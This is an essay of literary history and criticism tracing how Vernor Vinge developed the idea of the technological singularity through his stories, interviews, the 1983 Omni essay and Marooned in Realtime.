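Sullivan calls Campbell's rejection "the root of it all". In this account, a great editor tells a beginner that he can't do something, and the beginner realises that nobody can. The story is appealing, but the evidence for it is thinner than its popularity suggests. We know about the letter from Vinge's memory of it, some twenty years or more after he received it. The afterword that discusses the letter alongside the singularity came out four years after he had presented the idea in *Omni*. By then he knew what he was looking for in his early work, and people tend to trace their important ideas to events that make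 a good anecdote.

Vinge also claimed less for the letter than his readers have. His afterword connects the abyss with "Bookworm, Run!", the story Campbell bought, and the rejection with practical advice about where to put superhuman characters. Vinge says that the published story "and its lesson" were important to him, and the lesson may include the letter, but he never writes that Campbell's refusal gave him the idea of the singularity. His sketch of the idea's history in his 1993 paper begins with von Neumann and Ulam.

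The rejection probably did matter in a smaller way. Pederson fears a mind that people can't defeat, which is a danger but not yet a limit on knowledge, since people can understand how they are losing. Campbell's two sentences are about what a person can imagine. Vinge's later idea depends on that limit to imagination, which the last line of "Bookworm, Run!" only hints at. If the rejection came after the story, Campbell stated outright what the story had hinted at, and gave Vinge a first-hand example of the limit that he could use from then on.

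In a paragraph he added to the afterword after 1993, Vinge wrote that his outlook in the 1960s was a product of ideas that others had spread, and he named Good, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider. The story supports this. When Dunbar pleads for his project at Norman's bedside, he calls it "human-computer symbiosis". Licklider had published a paper called "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960, two years before Vinge told his sister the plot. Vinge had no technical knowledge of computers at the time, so the phrase probably reached him second-hand.

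## Grimm's World (1969) and True Names (1981): Vinge's early superhuman characters

After Campbell's rejection, Vinge kept writing about people far cleverer than those around them. *Grimm's World* shows such a person from the outside, much as Campbell advised. *True Names*, published twelve years later, puts the reader inside a superhuman mind, but only briefly.

### Tatja Grimm, seen by other people

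*Grimm's World* began as a novella, "Grimm's Story", which Damon Knight published in his anthology *Orbit 4* in 1968. Knight then told Vinge he could get him a book contract if Vinge extended the story. Vinge wrote a sequel, and the two stories came out together as a novel in 1969. He added an opening story for the 1987 edition, *Tatja Grimm's World*. The critic at The Alexandrian finds the result disjointed as a novel and much better as three connected stories.

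The story is set on a planet without metals, where a publishing company sails from port to port on an enormous barge. Tatja Grimm grows up in a barbarian tribe and is so much more intelligent than the others that she leaves to look for people she can talk to. The civilised people she finds know more than her tribe did, but they aren't intelligent enough to make a difference to her. Carey points out in the review *Tatja Grimm's World* that all three parts are told mainly from the viewpoint of characters other than Tatja.

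The reader first sees Tatja from the point of view of Rey Guille, who edits the company's fiction magazine, *Fantasie*. In the opening chapter of Macmillan's edition of *Tatja Grimm's World*, his assistant brings him a filthy girl six feet tall, hoping to dress her up as Hrala the Barbarian Princess, the heroine of a popular series. Guille decides she is mentally disabled and "barely trainable" and, as a joke, hires her to read proofs. The crewman who found her says that around noon she planted her walking stick in the ground and seemed to be praying to it, with her face close to the tip of its shadow.

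She was almost certainly measuring the shadow. The length of a noon shadow gives the height of the sun, and two such measurements, taken a known distance apart on a north-south line, give the size of the planet. Guille should have recognised this, since he keeps a telescope in his office and is planning an editorial on spectrometry. A reader who does recognise it feels that Tatja is brilliant, and feels rather clever too. But Eratosthenes did the same thing in the third century BC, and Vinge needed only to know about it, because Tatja has to be more intelligent than Guille but not than Vinge himself.

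Vinge wrote that scene in the 1980s, but he had already kept Tatja at a distance in the older stories. In "Grimm's Story", a ruthless regent plans to burn the only complete set of *Fantasie*, a magazine published for more than seven hundred years. Tatja joins the rescue and uses her companions' devotion to the magazine to get herself accepted as the kingdom's long-lost heiress. It is an excellent confidence trick, but a human could have thought of it. The reader follows the people she is using, and so learns of the scheme from its result.

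At the end, Tatja meets visitors from space who are more than a match for her, and she has to work out which of them is her friend and which means to destroy her and do terrible things to her world. SF Encyclopedia says interstellar slavers exploit the planet. Olson, in *Singularity*, a survey of Vinge's career, calls the explanation of how such a genius arose there chilling. The visitors turn Tatja from the cleverest person in the world into a newcomer among equals or betters. She now has to decide which stranger to trust, a problem any reader understands, so Vinge never has to show what she would have done with centuries of unchallenged superiority.

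### Two hackers and a continent's computers

In *True Names*, Vinge (1981) gives superhuman intelligence to the viewpoint character himself. Roger Pollack writes interactive novels and is secretly a hacker called Mr. Slippery. He and his friends, the Coven, enter the world's computer networks through electrodes on the scalp and experience them as a country of swamps, castles and spells. They hide their real names even from each other, since anyone who learns one can blackmail its owner. Federal agents have learned Pollack's name and force him to hunt for the Mailman, an unknown intruder who has been rewriting the programs that the government uses to make decisions. Erythrina, one of the most powerful of the Coven, joins him.

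At first the two hackers only become faster. The agents give them access to federal files, and in fifteen seconds they learn more about how the Justice Department works than the Coven had in fifteen months. They then want to search the records of transmissions from space, which would take several hours. Pollack quietly takes over the computers of several hundred users, Erythrina does much the same, and they get through five years of records in three minutes. Erythrina remarks that the government could have done nearly as much in a couple of months. This is weak superhumanity, and to write it Vinge only had to decide how long each task would take.

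Then they seize spare computers all over North America. Ten million telephone conversations and the continent's entire video output reach them at once. It hurts, and Pollack panics. Erythrina tells him to use everything, "not just the inputs". He sees that the captured computers can sort the data before it reaches him, as parts of the brain do with signals from the senses, and he spreads his consciousness across them. An engineer could follow this explanation, and it is more or less the last one Vinge gives of how the enlarged mind works.

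Vinge describes the human Pollack as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". Pollack notices every cheque that clears, and more than three hundred million lives pass before his senses. The metaphor conveys the size of his mind very well, but Vinge describes its contents only by listing things Pollack is aware of. When he and Erythrina look at each other, they communicate through something closer to movement than to speech. Her smile is full of meanings she could never have expressed before, but Vinge doesn't say what they are. She then says, "Pity the poor Mailman now!", which she could also have said before.

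Earlier in the novella, Vinge explains how a short description can evoke a vivid scene. The electrodes carry very little data, but Pollack feels water seeping into his boots because his imagination fills in the rest, much as a sympathetic reader's does from a few dozen words. This works for a swamp because Pollack and the reader have both had wet feet. But a reader has no memories of being a continent, so he or she can fill in the cathedral only by imagining a larger version of ordinary attention.

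The hackers' actions are easier to picture. They find a trail of promotions and transfers that don't quite follow the rules. They break into the military networks, go through fifty years of messages, including the requisitions for toilet paper, and notice gaps. The agents, now terrified of Pollack, send helicopter gunships to his house, and he alters the coded orders so that the gunships attack an empty stretch of the Pacific. When an orbiting laser begins charging to fire at him, he thinks he has plenty of time, "at least two or three seconds". A large and well-informed staff could have done all this, given enough time.

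Another mind already controls the laser, and Vinge writes the struggle over it as hand-to-hand combat, with slashing, squeezing and breaking bones. The opponent looks like DON.MAC, a hacker from the Coven, but Erythrina realises that it is a program. It cuts her off by blacking out her part of Rhode Island. Pollack can reconnect her only if she tells him her real name and address, which the government will then get from him, so the battle for the world's computers depends on whether she will trust him. She is frightened and hesitates for a second or two, a very long time for Pollack, before she tells him.

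After he and Erythrina win, Pollack can feel the warmth of the ocean currents and see the radiation belts around the Earth. The two of them could rule the world, but Erythrina runs a simulation and concludes that they would have to destroy at least four cities and set up a secret police, which would make them worse than the existing government. They decide against it. Although their senses and speed have grown enormously, their moral judgment hasn't changed, so the reader can follow the most important decision in the story.

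### Back to human size

Pollack gives up his powers one at a time, while the government closes off each area behind him. Vinge describes this as worse than stopping one's ears and blinding one's eyes, because Pollack is also losing the ability to think, like a lobotomy patient who only vaguely knows what is gone. Partway down, he notices that Erythrina is lagging behind and doing something complicated that he can no longer work out. He panics, thinking she has betrayed him, and is already too weak to stop her, but then she comes down too.

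Afterwards he remembers his time as a god as a fuzzy dream, and sometimes feels like a fish trying to imagine what a man in an aeroplane is feeling. This is convenient for Vinge, who might have to write the superhuman thoughts if the character could remember them. It is also quite plausible, because most of the thinking took place in machines he no longer controls, and a human brain may not have room for the result.

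Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, admired the novella, which also brought Vinge an invitation to a panel in 1982. In his afterword to the 1984 edition, Minsky argues that people use their minds much as they drive cars, without knowing how the engine works. People asked how they solved a problem usually say only that the answer occurred to them. Minsky was writing about consciousness, but his argument is also useful to a novelist. If people never see the processes that produce their thoughts, Vinge can leave out the processes that produce Pollack's and still describe accurately what it is like to be Pollack.

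Vinge still has to supply Pollack's thoughts. At the height of Pollack's powers, they are all perceptions, tactics or worries, and none is beyond a human being with enough time and information. The Alexandrian praises Vinge for going perhaps as deep as anyone can into the incomprehensible before he pulls back to a human drama. But the human drama continues throughout, and it makes those pages readable.

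Campbell's objection is too broad if it rules out Pollack. A writer can take a viewpoint character past the human level if the change is brief, if only some of the character's abilities grow, or if the character returns to the human level and forgets. Vinge used all three methods, but he still hadn't shown a mind that was different in kind from ours, and better, and stayed that way.

### The Mailman's slowness

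The Mailman might have been such a mind. It talks to the Coven only through an old teleprinter in their imaginary castle, and takes between an hour and a week to reply. Erythrina argues that the delay must be real, because nobody would accept such a handicap just to bluff. She first suspects that the Mailman is an alien invader in the asteroid belt, at least half an hour away by radio.

Erythrina later discovers that the Mailman is a program that has been on Earth all along. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small core program that would run inside large networks and gradually become more powerful and more aware. Their managers cancelled the project because they saw a resemblance to Frankenstein, or perhaps a threat to their own positions, but she thinks someone carelessly left a copy behind.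 The copy grew and kept doing its job, which came to include protecting the networks from their owners.

Vinge got part of the idea from a real conversation. The historian Abbate, in *True Risks*, quotes Vinge's account of chatting with a stranger while both were logged into the same computer under false names. Vinge ended the chat by claiming to be a personality simulator that would soon give itself away if it kept talking. The Mailman also risks giving itself away in conversation, and avoids this by answering slowly.

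In True Names, the Mailman is a program that needs hours of computing to produce a few seconds of self-awareness. It has been running for several years but has been conscious, in the human sense, for only fifteen or twenty hours. If "several" means three, it thinks roughly 1,500 times more slowly than a person, the reverse of the fast-thinking prisoner in Vinge's 1993 paper. The Mailman can make long plans but can't react to anything, so it leaves the fighting to DON.MAC, which is very fast but has no imagination. Pollack and Erythrina win largely because of this weakness. Because they never face an opponent that is both quick and original, Vinge doesn't have to write one.

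Vinge also tells the reader almost nothing of what the Mailman thinks. Its one message to Pollack is a threat in capital letters that ends by calling him a sucker. After the battle, the two hackers find hundreds of trillions of bytes of program that make no sense to them, and scramble it all. The program was the Mailman, but Pollack doesn't realise that he has helped to kill a conscious being, even with a planet's computers to think with. Erythrina works it out during the minutes when she lags behind on the way down, but Vinge keeps the viewpoint with Pollack, so the reader doesn't see the cleverest piece of reasoning in the novella.

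### Erythrina's future

About ten weeks later, another member of the Coven warns Pollack that something like the Mailman is still at large, and that its style resembles Erythrina's. Pollack buys a ceramic pistol and goes to Providence to find her. She turns out to be Debby Charteris, an old woman who started out as a keypunch operator. She has had a stroke, and her mind wanders. When she is on the network, a program she wrote keeps a backup of the last thirty seconds and reloads her short-term memory whenever her attention fails. This is a modest and touching form of intelligence amplification, which mainly restores what she has lost with age.

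She tells him that she has also adapted the Mailman's core to take on a human personality. Each time she enters the network she transfers a little more of herself, and when her body dies the copy will go on. It will be as slow as the Mailman was, "at least till I design faster processors". She is describing the start of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, with herself as the machine. She also says the agents bugging the room can't hear any of this because she is feeding them a fake, tearful conversation, though Vinge doesn't explain how she does it.

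Pollack could probably still stop her but decides not to. He reflects that humanity's slavery or greatness now depends on the goodwill of one or two people, and he is thankful that the person is Erythrina. He trusts what she will become because he knows what she is now, and the reader trusts her for the same reason. Campbell had recommended this method to Clifford Simak for supermen who were still young, and Vinge uses it with a woman near the end of her life. Minsky raises a doubt about the method in his afterword when he asks whether such an enlarged copy would be the same person or only a new being that resembled her.

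In the final lines, Pollack comes close, for an instant, to understanding things that were once obvious to him. Processors will keep getting faster, and one day everyone will own the computing power that now takes a planet's resources. Beyond that he can see only "millennia. And Ery." Pollack had godlike powers for only minutes. Erythrina's transformation will be permanent, but Vinge ends the story while she is still an old woman holding his hand.

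## The 1982 panel and the 1983 Omni essay: a writer's problem becomes a claim about history

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its 1982 meeting at Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Marvin Minsky, who later wrote the afterword to *True Names*, sat on a panel there with several science-fiction writers, including Vinge, Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. Vinge told the audience that a machine as intelligent as a human would shake the world, but that whatever happened after a superhuman machine arrived would be unintelligible. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the word "singularity" probably came to him while he was speaking.

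Vinge illustrated the point in that interview with Mark Twain and a goldfish. Earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected, he said, but people could understand them afterward. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. This improves on the television example in the afterword to "Bookworm, Run!" because it shows a failure of explanation as well as prediction. Vinge still assumes that we would be like the goldfish rather than Twain when faced with greater minds.

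Vinge thought the idea had been around since the 1950s and that his only special contribution on the panel was the term. He dated its first use to 1982 in several interviews, all from 2001 or later. The evidence for what he said in Pittsburgh is therefore his own memory, though his accounts agree well. When Jayme Lynn Blaschke asked him in 2003 whether the idea owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, he couldn't say, and added that his mathematical training gave him no special authority on the subject.

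### Nine hundred words in a magazine

After the panel, an editor at *Omni*, an American magazine that printed science journalism alongside science fiction, asked Vinge for an opinion piece. Sheckley may have connected Vinge with the magazine, since the Big Sky Library lists him among its editors over the years, but this is a guess. The piece, about 900 words long, appeared in January 1983 under the heading "First Word". Dick Teresi was then executive editor and Ellen Datlow was fiction editor, according to Author Wars' *Omni, January 1983*. Vinge calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces the magazine page from a scan by Josh Calder.

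In the essay's short central passage, Vinge predicts that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own. When we do, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", which he compares to the knotted space-time in the middle of a black hole, and people will no longer be able to understand the world. He believes the singularity already troubles a number of science-fiction writers, because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He says a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

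Vinge conflates a claim about minds, a claim about history and a claim about fiction, but a reader can accept any one of them and still doubt another.

Vinge's claim that people will create minds greater than their own is a prediction about engineering. In 1983 he said only that this would happen "soon". Ten years later he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The prediction could come true without making the world unintelligible, because the greater minds might explain themselves well or have little interest in changing how people live.

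Vinge's claim about history includes a prediction that people like us will not understand what comes next. He gave a reason in *Locus* in 2001, in a passage quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*. After the singularity "the creative impetus would not be from us", he said, and so the result would be in some sense unknowable. Vinge was thinking of a world that keeps changing because something cleverer than its human observers keeps having ideas. Such a world would be harder to understand than the tides, which people did not make either but which don't invent anything.

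The claim about fiction depends on the word "soon". If greater minds were ten thousand years away, a novelist could fill the centuries before then with starships without contradicting anything. The claim also depends on a premise about starships, which Vinge supplied twenty years later when he told Blaschke that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not yet reached its singularity. Presumably he thought that any people able to travel between stars would have learned to build greater minds first. The claim applies only to writers who want to be realistic, and those who don't mind an implausible future can still write about galactic empires.

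The claim about fiction could be true even if the claim about history were false. People living in 2100 may understand their world well, but that would not have helped a novelist in 1983. The novelist's trouble doesn't prove the claim about history either, because other people might be better than novelists at predicting the future.

Vinge used nuclear war as a plot device, not a prediction. In a story, the war wrecks the laboratories and factories that would otherwise have produced the greater minds, and the survivors are still people a reader can understand. He described the method to Blaschke as a disaster big enough to knock civilisation down to a lower technological level. The writer can then describe a mix of old and new technology that includes advanced gadgets but no thinking machines. The word "impossible" in the *Omni* essay is therefore conditional. Vinge thought a realistic story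 about the distant future was possible if something had stopped progress along the way, and in 1983 nuclear war was the most believable way for that to happen.

Vinge does not name the writers he calls haunted in the passage. He told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress mostly run into the problem independently. If that is right, a writer could have discovered it by following a trend in computing far enough, without a rejection letter from Campbell.

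### Infinity, shock waves and black holes

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function or equation stops behaving well enough for the usual methods to work. Sometimes a quantity grows without limit near that point, as 1/*x* does near zero. But the V-shaped graph of the absolute value of *x* also has a singular point at zero. Its height there is zero, but it has no slope because it changes abruptly from falling to rising.

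In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) described a singularity as the point where a function goes infinite and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge left infinity out of his answer and said the reason for the word was that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

He had good reason to leave it out. In his 1993 paper he wrote of "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth never reaches infinity, since something that doubles every year is still finite in any given year. To reach infinity on a particular date, the doublings have to speed up. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Vinge did write that greater minds might create still greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and one could turn that remark into such a curve, although no physical machine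 could follow it to the end. His argument doesn't require this, because the novelist's problem begins as soon as the first mind passes the human level.

The comparison with a shock wave suits his purpose better. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original text of his NASA paper, wrote that the singularity moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed, "Like the shock in a compressible flow". Air in front of a slow aircraft moves aside because pressure waves run ahead at the speed of sound and push it. An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns its own pressure waves. The air ahead then gets no warning and meets a shock, a very thin layer in which pressure and density jump. In front of a blunt nose the shock stands some way ahead, and as the aircraft speeds up it moves in closer. Vinge's sentence follows a paragraph about how quickly radical ideas become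 commonplace. When he began writing, he says, an idea took decades to reach the general culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. (He admits that he may just have been losing his imagination with age.)

Pressure and density stay finite on both sides of a shock wave, but the equations for smooth flow fail at the shock itself because they assume gradual change and the change there is sudden. According to PBS's *Are Singularities Real*, such a singularity meets the mathematical definition but comes from an idealisation, since no real shock wave is perfectly thin. A dripping tap also produces a singularity, because the equation for the water's surface fails at the instant a drop pinches off. A physicist could in principle work out what happens at that instant from the atoms. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, when an early model of the atom contained singularities,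 physicists concluded that the model was wrong and spent several decades replacing it with quantum theory.

In these cases only the model breaks down, and a better one replaces it. This fits one of Vinge's 1993 definitions of the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". But the comparison supports him only in part, because physicists did find better models, and he thinks that people like us will never have one for the singularity. Engineers can even calculate the state of the air behind a shock from its state in front, because mass, momentum and energy are conserved across it. So what follows an abrupt change can be predictable even when the usual equations fail. Vinge dropped the sentence about the shock from later versions of the paper, perhaps only to save space.

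The black hole comparison gives more support to the idea that the future is unknowable. General relativity, the standard theory of gravity, predicts a point of infinite density at a black hole's centre. An event horizon surrounds it, and nothing that crosses this boundary can get back out, not even light. In *Omni*, Vinge compares the future to the centre. In later interviews he talks more about what an observer can learn from outside. He told *Lightspeed* that only a few types of information come out of a black hole, and that the singularity was a social or technological example of the same sort of thing. In the standard theory, an outsider can measure a settled black hole's mass, electric charge and rotation, but can't tell what fell in. By analogy, we might be able to see that greater minds existed, and perhaps how much electricity they used, without learning what they used it for.

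An event horizon is a limit only for people who stay outside it. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made much the same point about Vinge's term "singularity" at the 1982 conference, where the two men first met. Vinge told the story in a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). Moravec agreed with everything except the term. To someone taking part, he said, the transition would be smooth and quite clear, and "I intend to ride that curve". He meant that his own intelligence would rise along with the machines'.

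Vinge accepted much of this. He told Orban that he believed in the event horizon more strongly than most people did, but that it might be "a moot point" if we became smarter on the way. In the *Lightspeed* interview, he said the world after the singularity would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me" but not to people who had amplified their own intelligence.

That is a real retreat from the *Omni* essay, where the world passes beyond "our" understanding, but it weakens the claim about fiction much less. Moravec might come to understand the year 2080 by growing into it, but nobody can write a novel with that understanding now. Vinge told Blaschke, with regret, that "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". Even if an amplified novelist could send back a truthful book, its readers would still have ordinary brains and might not understand it.

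### Von Neumann's singularity and the dictionary's

Ulam's memoir of von Neumann, which contains the phrase "essential singularity", appeared twenty-five years before the *Omni* essay. In the 2001 *Locus* interview, Vinge said that von Neumann had expected a similarly unknowable future, but not one caused by greater-than-human minds. Vinge doubted this, and told Orban that progress probably wouldn't outrun people's understanding unless someone made or became something smarter than human. In the 1993 paper, he expected a future without such minds to bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

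A novelist could write about that glut. Too much would arrive too quickly, but a human would have thought of each thing and could explain it to another human. The novelist could pick one family or one street and spend several years on the book, as a writer can with a weakly superhuman character. But the future in Vinge's essay would contain things the novelist could not understand, however long they took.

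"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the mathematics of functions of complex numbers. It means a point near which a function takes every possible value, with at most one exception, infinitely often, however closely one zooms in. This makes it a very apt image for a future about which nothing definite can be said. Ulam and von Neumann both knew the term, but Ulam may have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

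The earliest quotation in the entry for "singularity" in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* is Vinge's passage from *Omni*, and the editors are still asking for older examples. They define the word as any point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, especially the point at which artificial intelligence outpaces human intelligence. Ulam's sentence from 1958 arguably fits the broader part of that definition, but the entry doesn't quote it separately. Perhaps the editors thought Ulam was borrowing a word from mathematics for a single comparison, not naming an event. Vinge began in almost the same way, with "a kind of singularity", but he wrote "this singularity" in the next sentence and was capitalizing it as "the Singularity" by 1993.

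The dictionary's next quotation comes from "The Gentle Seduction", a story by Marc Stiegler that *Analog* published in April 1989. The quoted lines describe the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. The passage credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", apparently a misprint, but the idea is closer to von Neumann's. The lines don't mention greater minds, which Vinge considered essential, so the word's meaning was already starting to shift six years after the *Omni* essay.

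### From a wall to a bag of tricks

Vinge returned to the problem in 1993, writing that hard science-fiction writers felt an "opaque wall" across the future. He now placed that wall closer than he had in the 1983 *Omni* essay, when he thought writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an *interstellar* future and put the limit at about a century. Ten years later, he wrote that galactic empires might once have seemed a post-human domain, but "Now, sadly, even interplanetary ones are." By his own dates for the singularity, writers could extrapolate realistically only twelve to thirty-seven years ahead.

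He suggested that science-fiction writers felt the wall early because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do. Novelists have to describe particular people and places, so they discover that they have nothing to say long before essayists, who can simply write that life will be very different.

Vinge expected people in other creative fields to face the same dilemma as the singularity approached. His example was comic-book writers, some of whom had told him they worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. This example is weaker than he makes it sound, because those writers understand the technology and only struggle to impress anybody with it, whereas hard science-fiction writers can't make sense of the technology itself.

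In the same paper he considered two famous devices from science fiction as if they were real policies. Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which *Analog* serialised in the 1960s, has a law against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". The law lets Herbert write about an interstellar empire in the far future that people still run. Vinge thought that a real law like this would merely ensure that somebody else built the machines first, because the military and economic advantages were too great. The second device was Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which keep his robots obedient and safe. Vinge called Asimov's dream "a wonderful one", but argued that a machine under rules strict enough for safety would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

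Herbert and Asimov had each found a way to keep a future comprehensible, but Vinge did not believe that either way would work in reality. A novelist who agreed could use them only by writing about a future that he or she thought would not happen.

By the early 2000s Vinge was more relaxed about this. *The Transhumanist Reader*, a 2013 anthology, reprints the 1993 paper with additions he probably wrote around 2003, since one of them includes the phrase "Now in 2003". In another, he says that space adventures can now be classified by how their authors deal with the plausibility of superhuman machines. He adds that he and his colleagues have "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. The nuclear war of 1983 and Herbert's law are both examples of these tricks.

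He told Blaschke in 2003 that a reader of hard science fiction can often spot the trick an author has used to deal with superhuman minds. They may not have arrived yet, something may forcibly hold them offstage, or they may be under some constraint, so the author can still tell a story about "human-size characters". In *Omni* he had called the extrapolation behind realistic stories about such futures impossible, but by 2003 he was calling the stories "very hard" to write. The tricks help an author write the novel, but they don't weaken the claim about history, because a writer would need them only if he believed that greater minds could arrive and would be hard to understand.

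SF Encyclopedia lists other ways to avoid showing a superhuman mind directly, some much older than Vinge's essay. In James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), a cat and various rodents outgrow their natural intelligence before the human characters do, so White can write about rising intelligence starting at an animal's level, as Vinge did with his chimpanzee. In *Blood Music*, Greg Bear writes about people who are immune to a biological transformation that is overtaking everyone else, so he doesn't need a war to delay the change. Vinge's original paper cites Bear's story as a picture of the change arriving within hours, and the reprint changes this to a few hundred hours.

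## Marooned in Realtime (1986): a novel about people who missed the singularity

In *Omni*, Vinge had suggested using a nuclear war to keep a distant future comprehensible to readers. In *Marooned in Realtime*, published three years later, he let progress continue until the human race disappears, some time in the twenty-third century, and wrote about a few hundred people who were absent when it happened. *Analog* serialised the novel between May and August 1986, and Bluejay Books published it that September. In *Murder in deep time*, Walton (2009) calls it the book that introduces the idea of the singularity. The *Omni* essay came first, but in nine hundred words Vinge could do little more than assert the idea, while the novel had to supply dates, witnesses and ruins.

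### A sphere in which time stops

These people survive inside bobbles, which Vinge had invented for *The Peace War* (1984). A bobble is a mirrored sphere that a machine can put around anything from a weapon to a capitol building. Heat and nuclear explosions have no effect on it. In that novel, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California invent the machine. The people who control it call themselves the Peace Authority, and they bobble the world's armies and governments, along with anything that might be used to make a weapon. Nobody can open a bobble, so everyone assumes that whatever is inside is gone for good.

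The main story takes place about fifty years later, in 2048, when the oldest bobbles unexpectedly burst. The people inside haven't aged, because time had stopped for them. A boy with a genius for mathematics then discovers how to control how long a bobble lasts and how to build a portable generator, and the resistance uses his work to overthrow the Authority. Olson admires the novel for showing how a genius works. Vinge's task was easier because the mathematics describes an imaginary object. Readers can't check the proof, so the boy's breakthrough only has to sound consistent.

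A bobble is therefore a one-way time machine. If a woman sets one for 300 years, she steps out after what feels like an instant, with only the knowledge and equipment she had when she went in. This is useful to a writer who believes that nobody can describe the singularity, because a character can be in a bobble when it happens and see none of it.

*The Peace War* also includes the kind of disaster Vinge had recommended in *Omni*. Plagues kill a large part of humanity, and the Authority holds back technology for half a century. The delay helps explain why greater-than-human intelligence arrives well over a century later in these books than in Vinge's forecast.

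### A few hundred people, fifty million years on

Some of the travellers in *Marooned in Realtime* wanted to see the future. Others were sent against their will, since bobbling people is a convenient way to get rid of them. *Put government in a museum* (Varga, 1987) is a review for a libertarian newsletter, and Varga's favourite group is the government of New Mexico, one of the last on Earth. By the end of the twenty-first century it survives mainly as an amusement park, where tourists come to pay taxes, vote and watch a real Congress. Its president finds this humiliating, so he and his followers jump 500 years ahead and find no one there.

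Marta and Yelén Korolev, a couple from about 2200, spend fifty million years collecting people who missed the singularity. They pass nearly all of that time in bobbles, coming out to pick up other travellers whose bobbles have burst. They are waiting for a very long-lasting bobble to burst, because the colony needs the hundred or so Peace Authority members inside it to have enough genetic variety to last. Varga puts the whole population at 500, more than Vinge's own count.

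Besides keeping the species alive, the Korolevs hope to rebuild civilisation until it reaches the singularity again and, as Olson puts it, "this time not miss it". Their plan makes it urgent to learn what happened to everyone else. The colonists should follow if humanity rose to something better, but they may be working towards their own deaths if it killed itself or something else killed it.

Although the novel is about the limits of prediction, Vinge describes the Earth of fifty million years from now in some detail. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* singles out its new species, rearranged continents and slower rotation. Much of this can be worked out from known processes. A continent that drifts five centimetres a year will move 2,500 kilometres in that time, and at the present rate of slowing the day will be roughly a quarter of an hour longer. Animals are harder to predict because evolution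 depends on accidents, but a biologist can tell a plausible new species from an impossible one. Vinge also doesn't have to predict new ideas, because no one is having any during that long period. He leaves out less than a century of the future, and can describe what comes before and after it.

### Two mysteries and one detective

When the colonists bobble themselves for the last wait, someone tampers with the Korolevs' computers to leave Marta outside and make the jump far longer than planned. Marta lives alone for decades without her machines and dies before anyone comes back. Yelén gives the case to Wil Brierson, a policeman whom a criminal had bobbled around the end of the twenty-first century.

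Brierson has a reputation he didn't earn. Walton explains that after Brierson vanished, his son grew up and wrote a series of books with his father as the detective hero, so everyone from a later period believes he is famous for his brilliance. Brierson knows that he is a competent officer whose son wrote well of him. The other characters have taken his brilliance on trust, as readers usually have to do with fiction about great minds.

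The suspects are the seven people with the most advanced technology, including Yelén, because nobody else could have broken into her systems. The murder inquiry gives Brierson a reason to visit each of them and ask what they think happened to the human race, which lets Vinge present their theories without a lecture. The answers also help Brierson judge the suspects. Someone who thinks advanced technology destroyed humanity, for example, might have a reason to stop the Korolevs from rebuilding it.

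One theory is that people destroyed themselves, by war or by ruining the environment. The abandoned cities fit this well enough, and history provides some precedent. But by the twenty-third century people were living and working far from Earth, so a ruined ecology would not have killed them, and a war would have had to reach them too. In the thesis *The Technological Singularity*, Stephens (2015) thinks Vinge treats such explanations as a twenty-first-century obsession and considers humans too resilient to have died out this way.

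Another theory is that aliens attacked, which could explain why people disappeared from several worlds at once. But it would be strange for attackers who had killed billions of people to then ignore the survivors for fifty million years. Bobbles would have protected the travellers for most of that time, but they came out occasionally and were not attacked.

The third theory is that humanity became something greater and left. Tunc Blumenthal, the last of the travellers to leave the old world, argues for it in a speech that Stephens quotes. Blumenthal says that nearly every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years, and that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, which is the basis of all progress. He guesses that by the middle of that century they could have reached any goal "you can state objectively, without internal contradictions". Fifty years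 later they would still have had goals, but he and his listeners could not have understood them. He thinks it is absurd to call this an extinction, and calls it a singularity.

The end of the speech is close to Vinge's afterword to "Bookworm, Run!", except that in the afterword Vinge allowed that people might find new models. Blumenthal rules this out, saying that "those new models are beyond our intelligence". He has just told his listeners that people were already increasing their intelligence, so by "our" he presumably means those who left too early.

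People who could achieve any consistent goal could also kill everyone, so his account of their power supports the suicide theory as much as his own. His theory also requires everybody to have gone. The world before the disappearance had almost no governments and many people who liked to be left alone, so a few of them would probably have refused. In the novel, nobody did, and all of the survivors were inside bobbles when the others disappeared.

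### The evidence from other stars

Della Lu, a former agent of the Peace Authority, is the only witness with evidence from outside the solar system. She has lived for about nine thousand years, most of them alone, exploring the galaxy while the Korolevs waited. Intelligent life proved extremely rare, but she found traces of two other civilisations, both of which had vanished in much the same way as humanity.

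This supports every theory, so it is less of a breakthrough than it sounds. The same attackers may have visited all three species, any species that invents powerful enough weapons may eventually use them, or all three may have been transformed. Lu can rule out an accident peculiar to Earth, such as a single disease, but little else.

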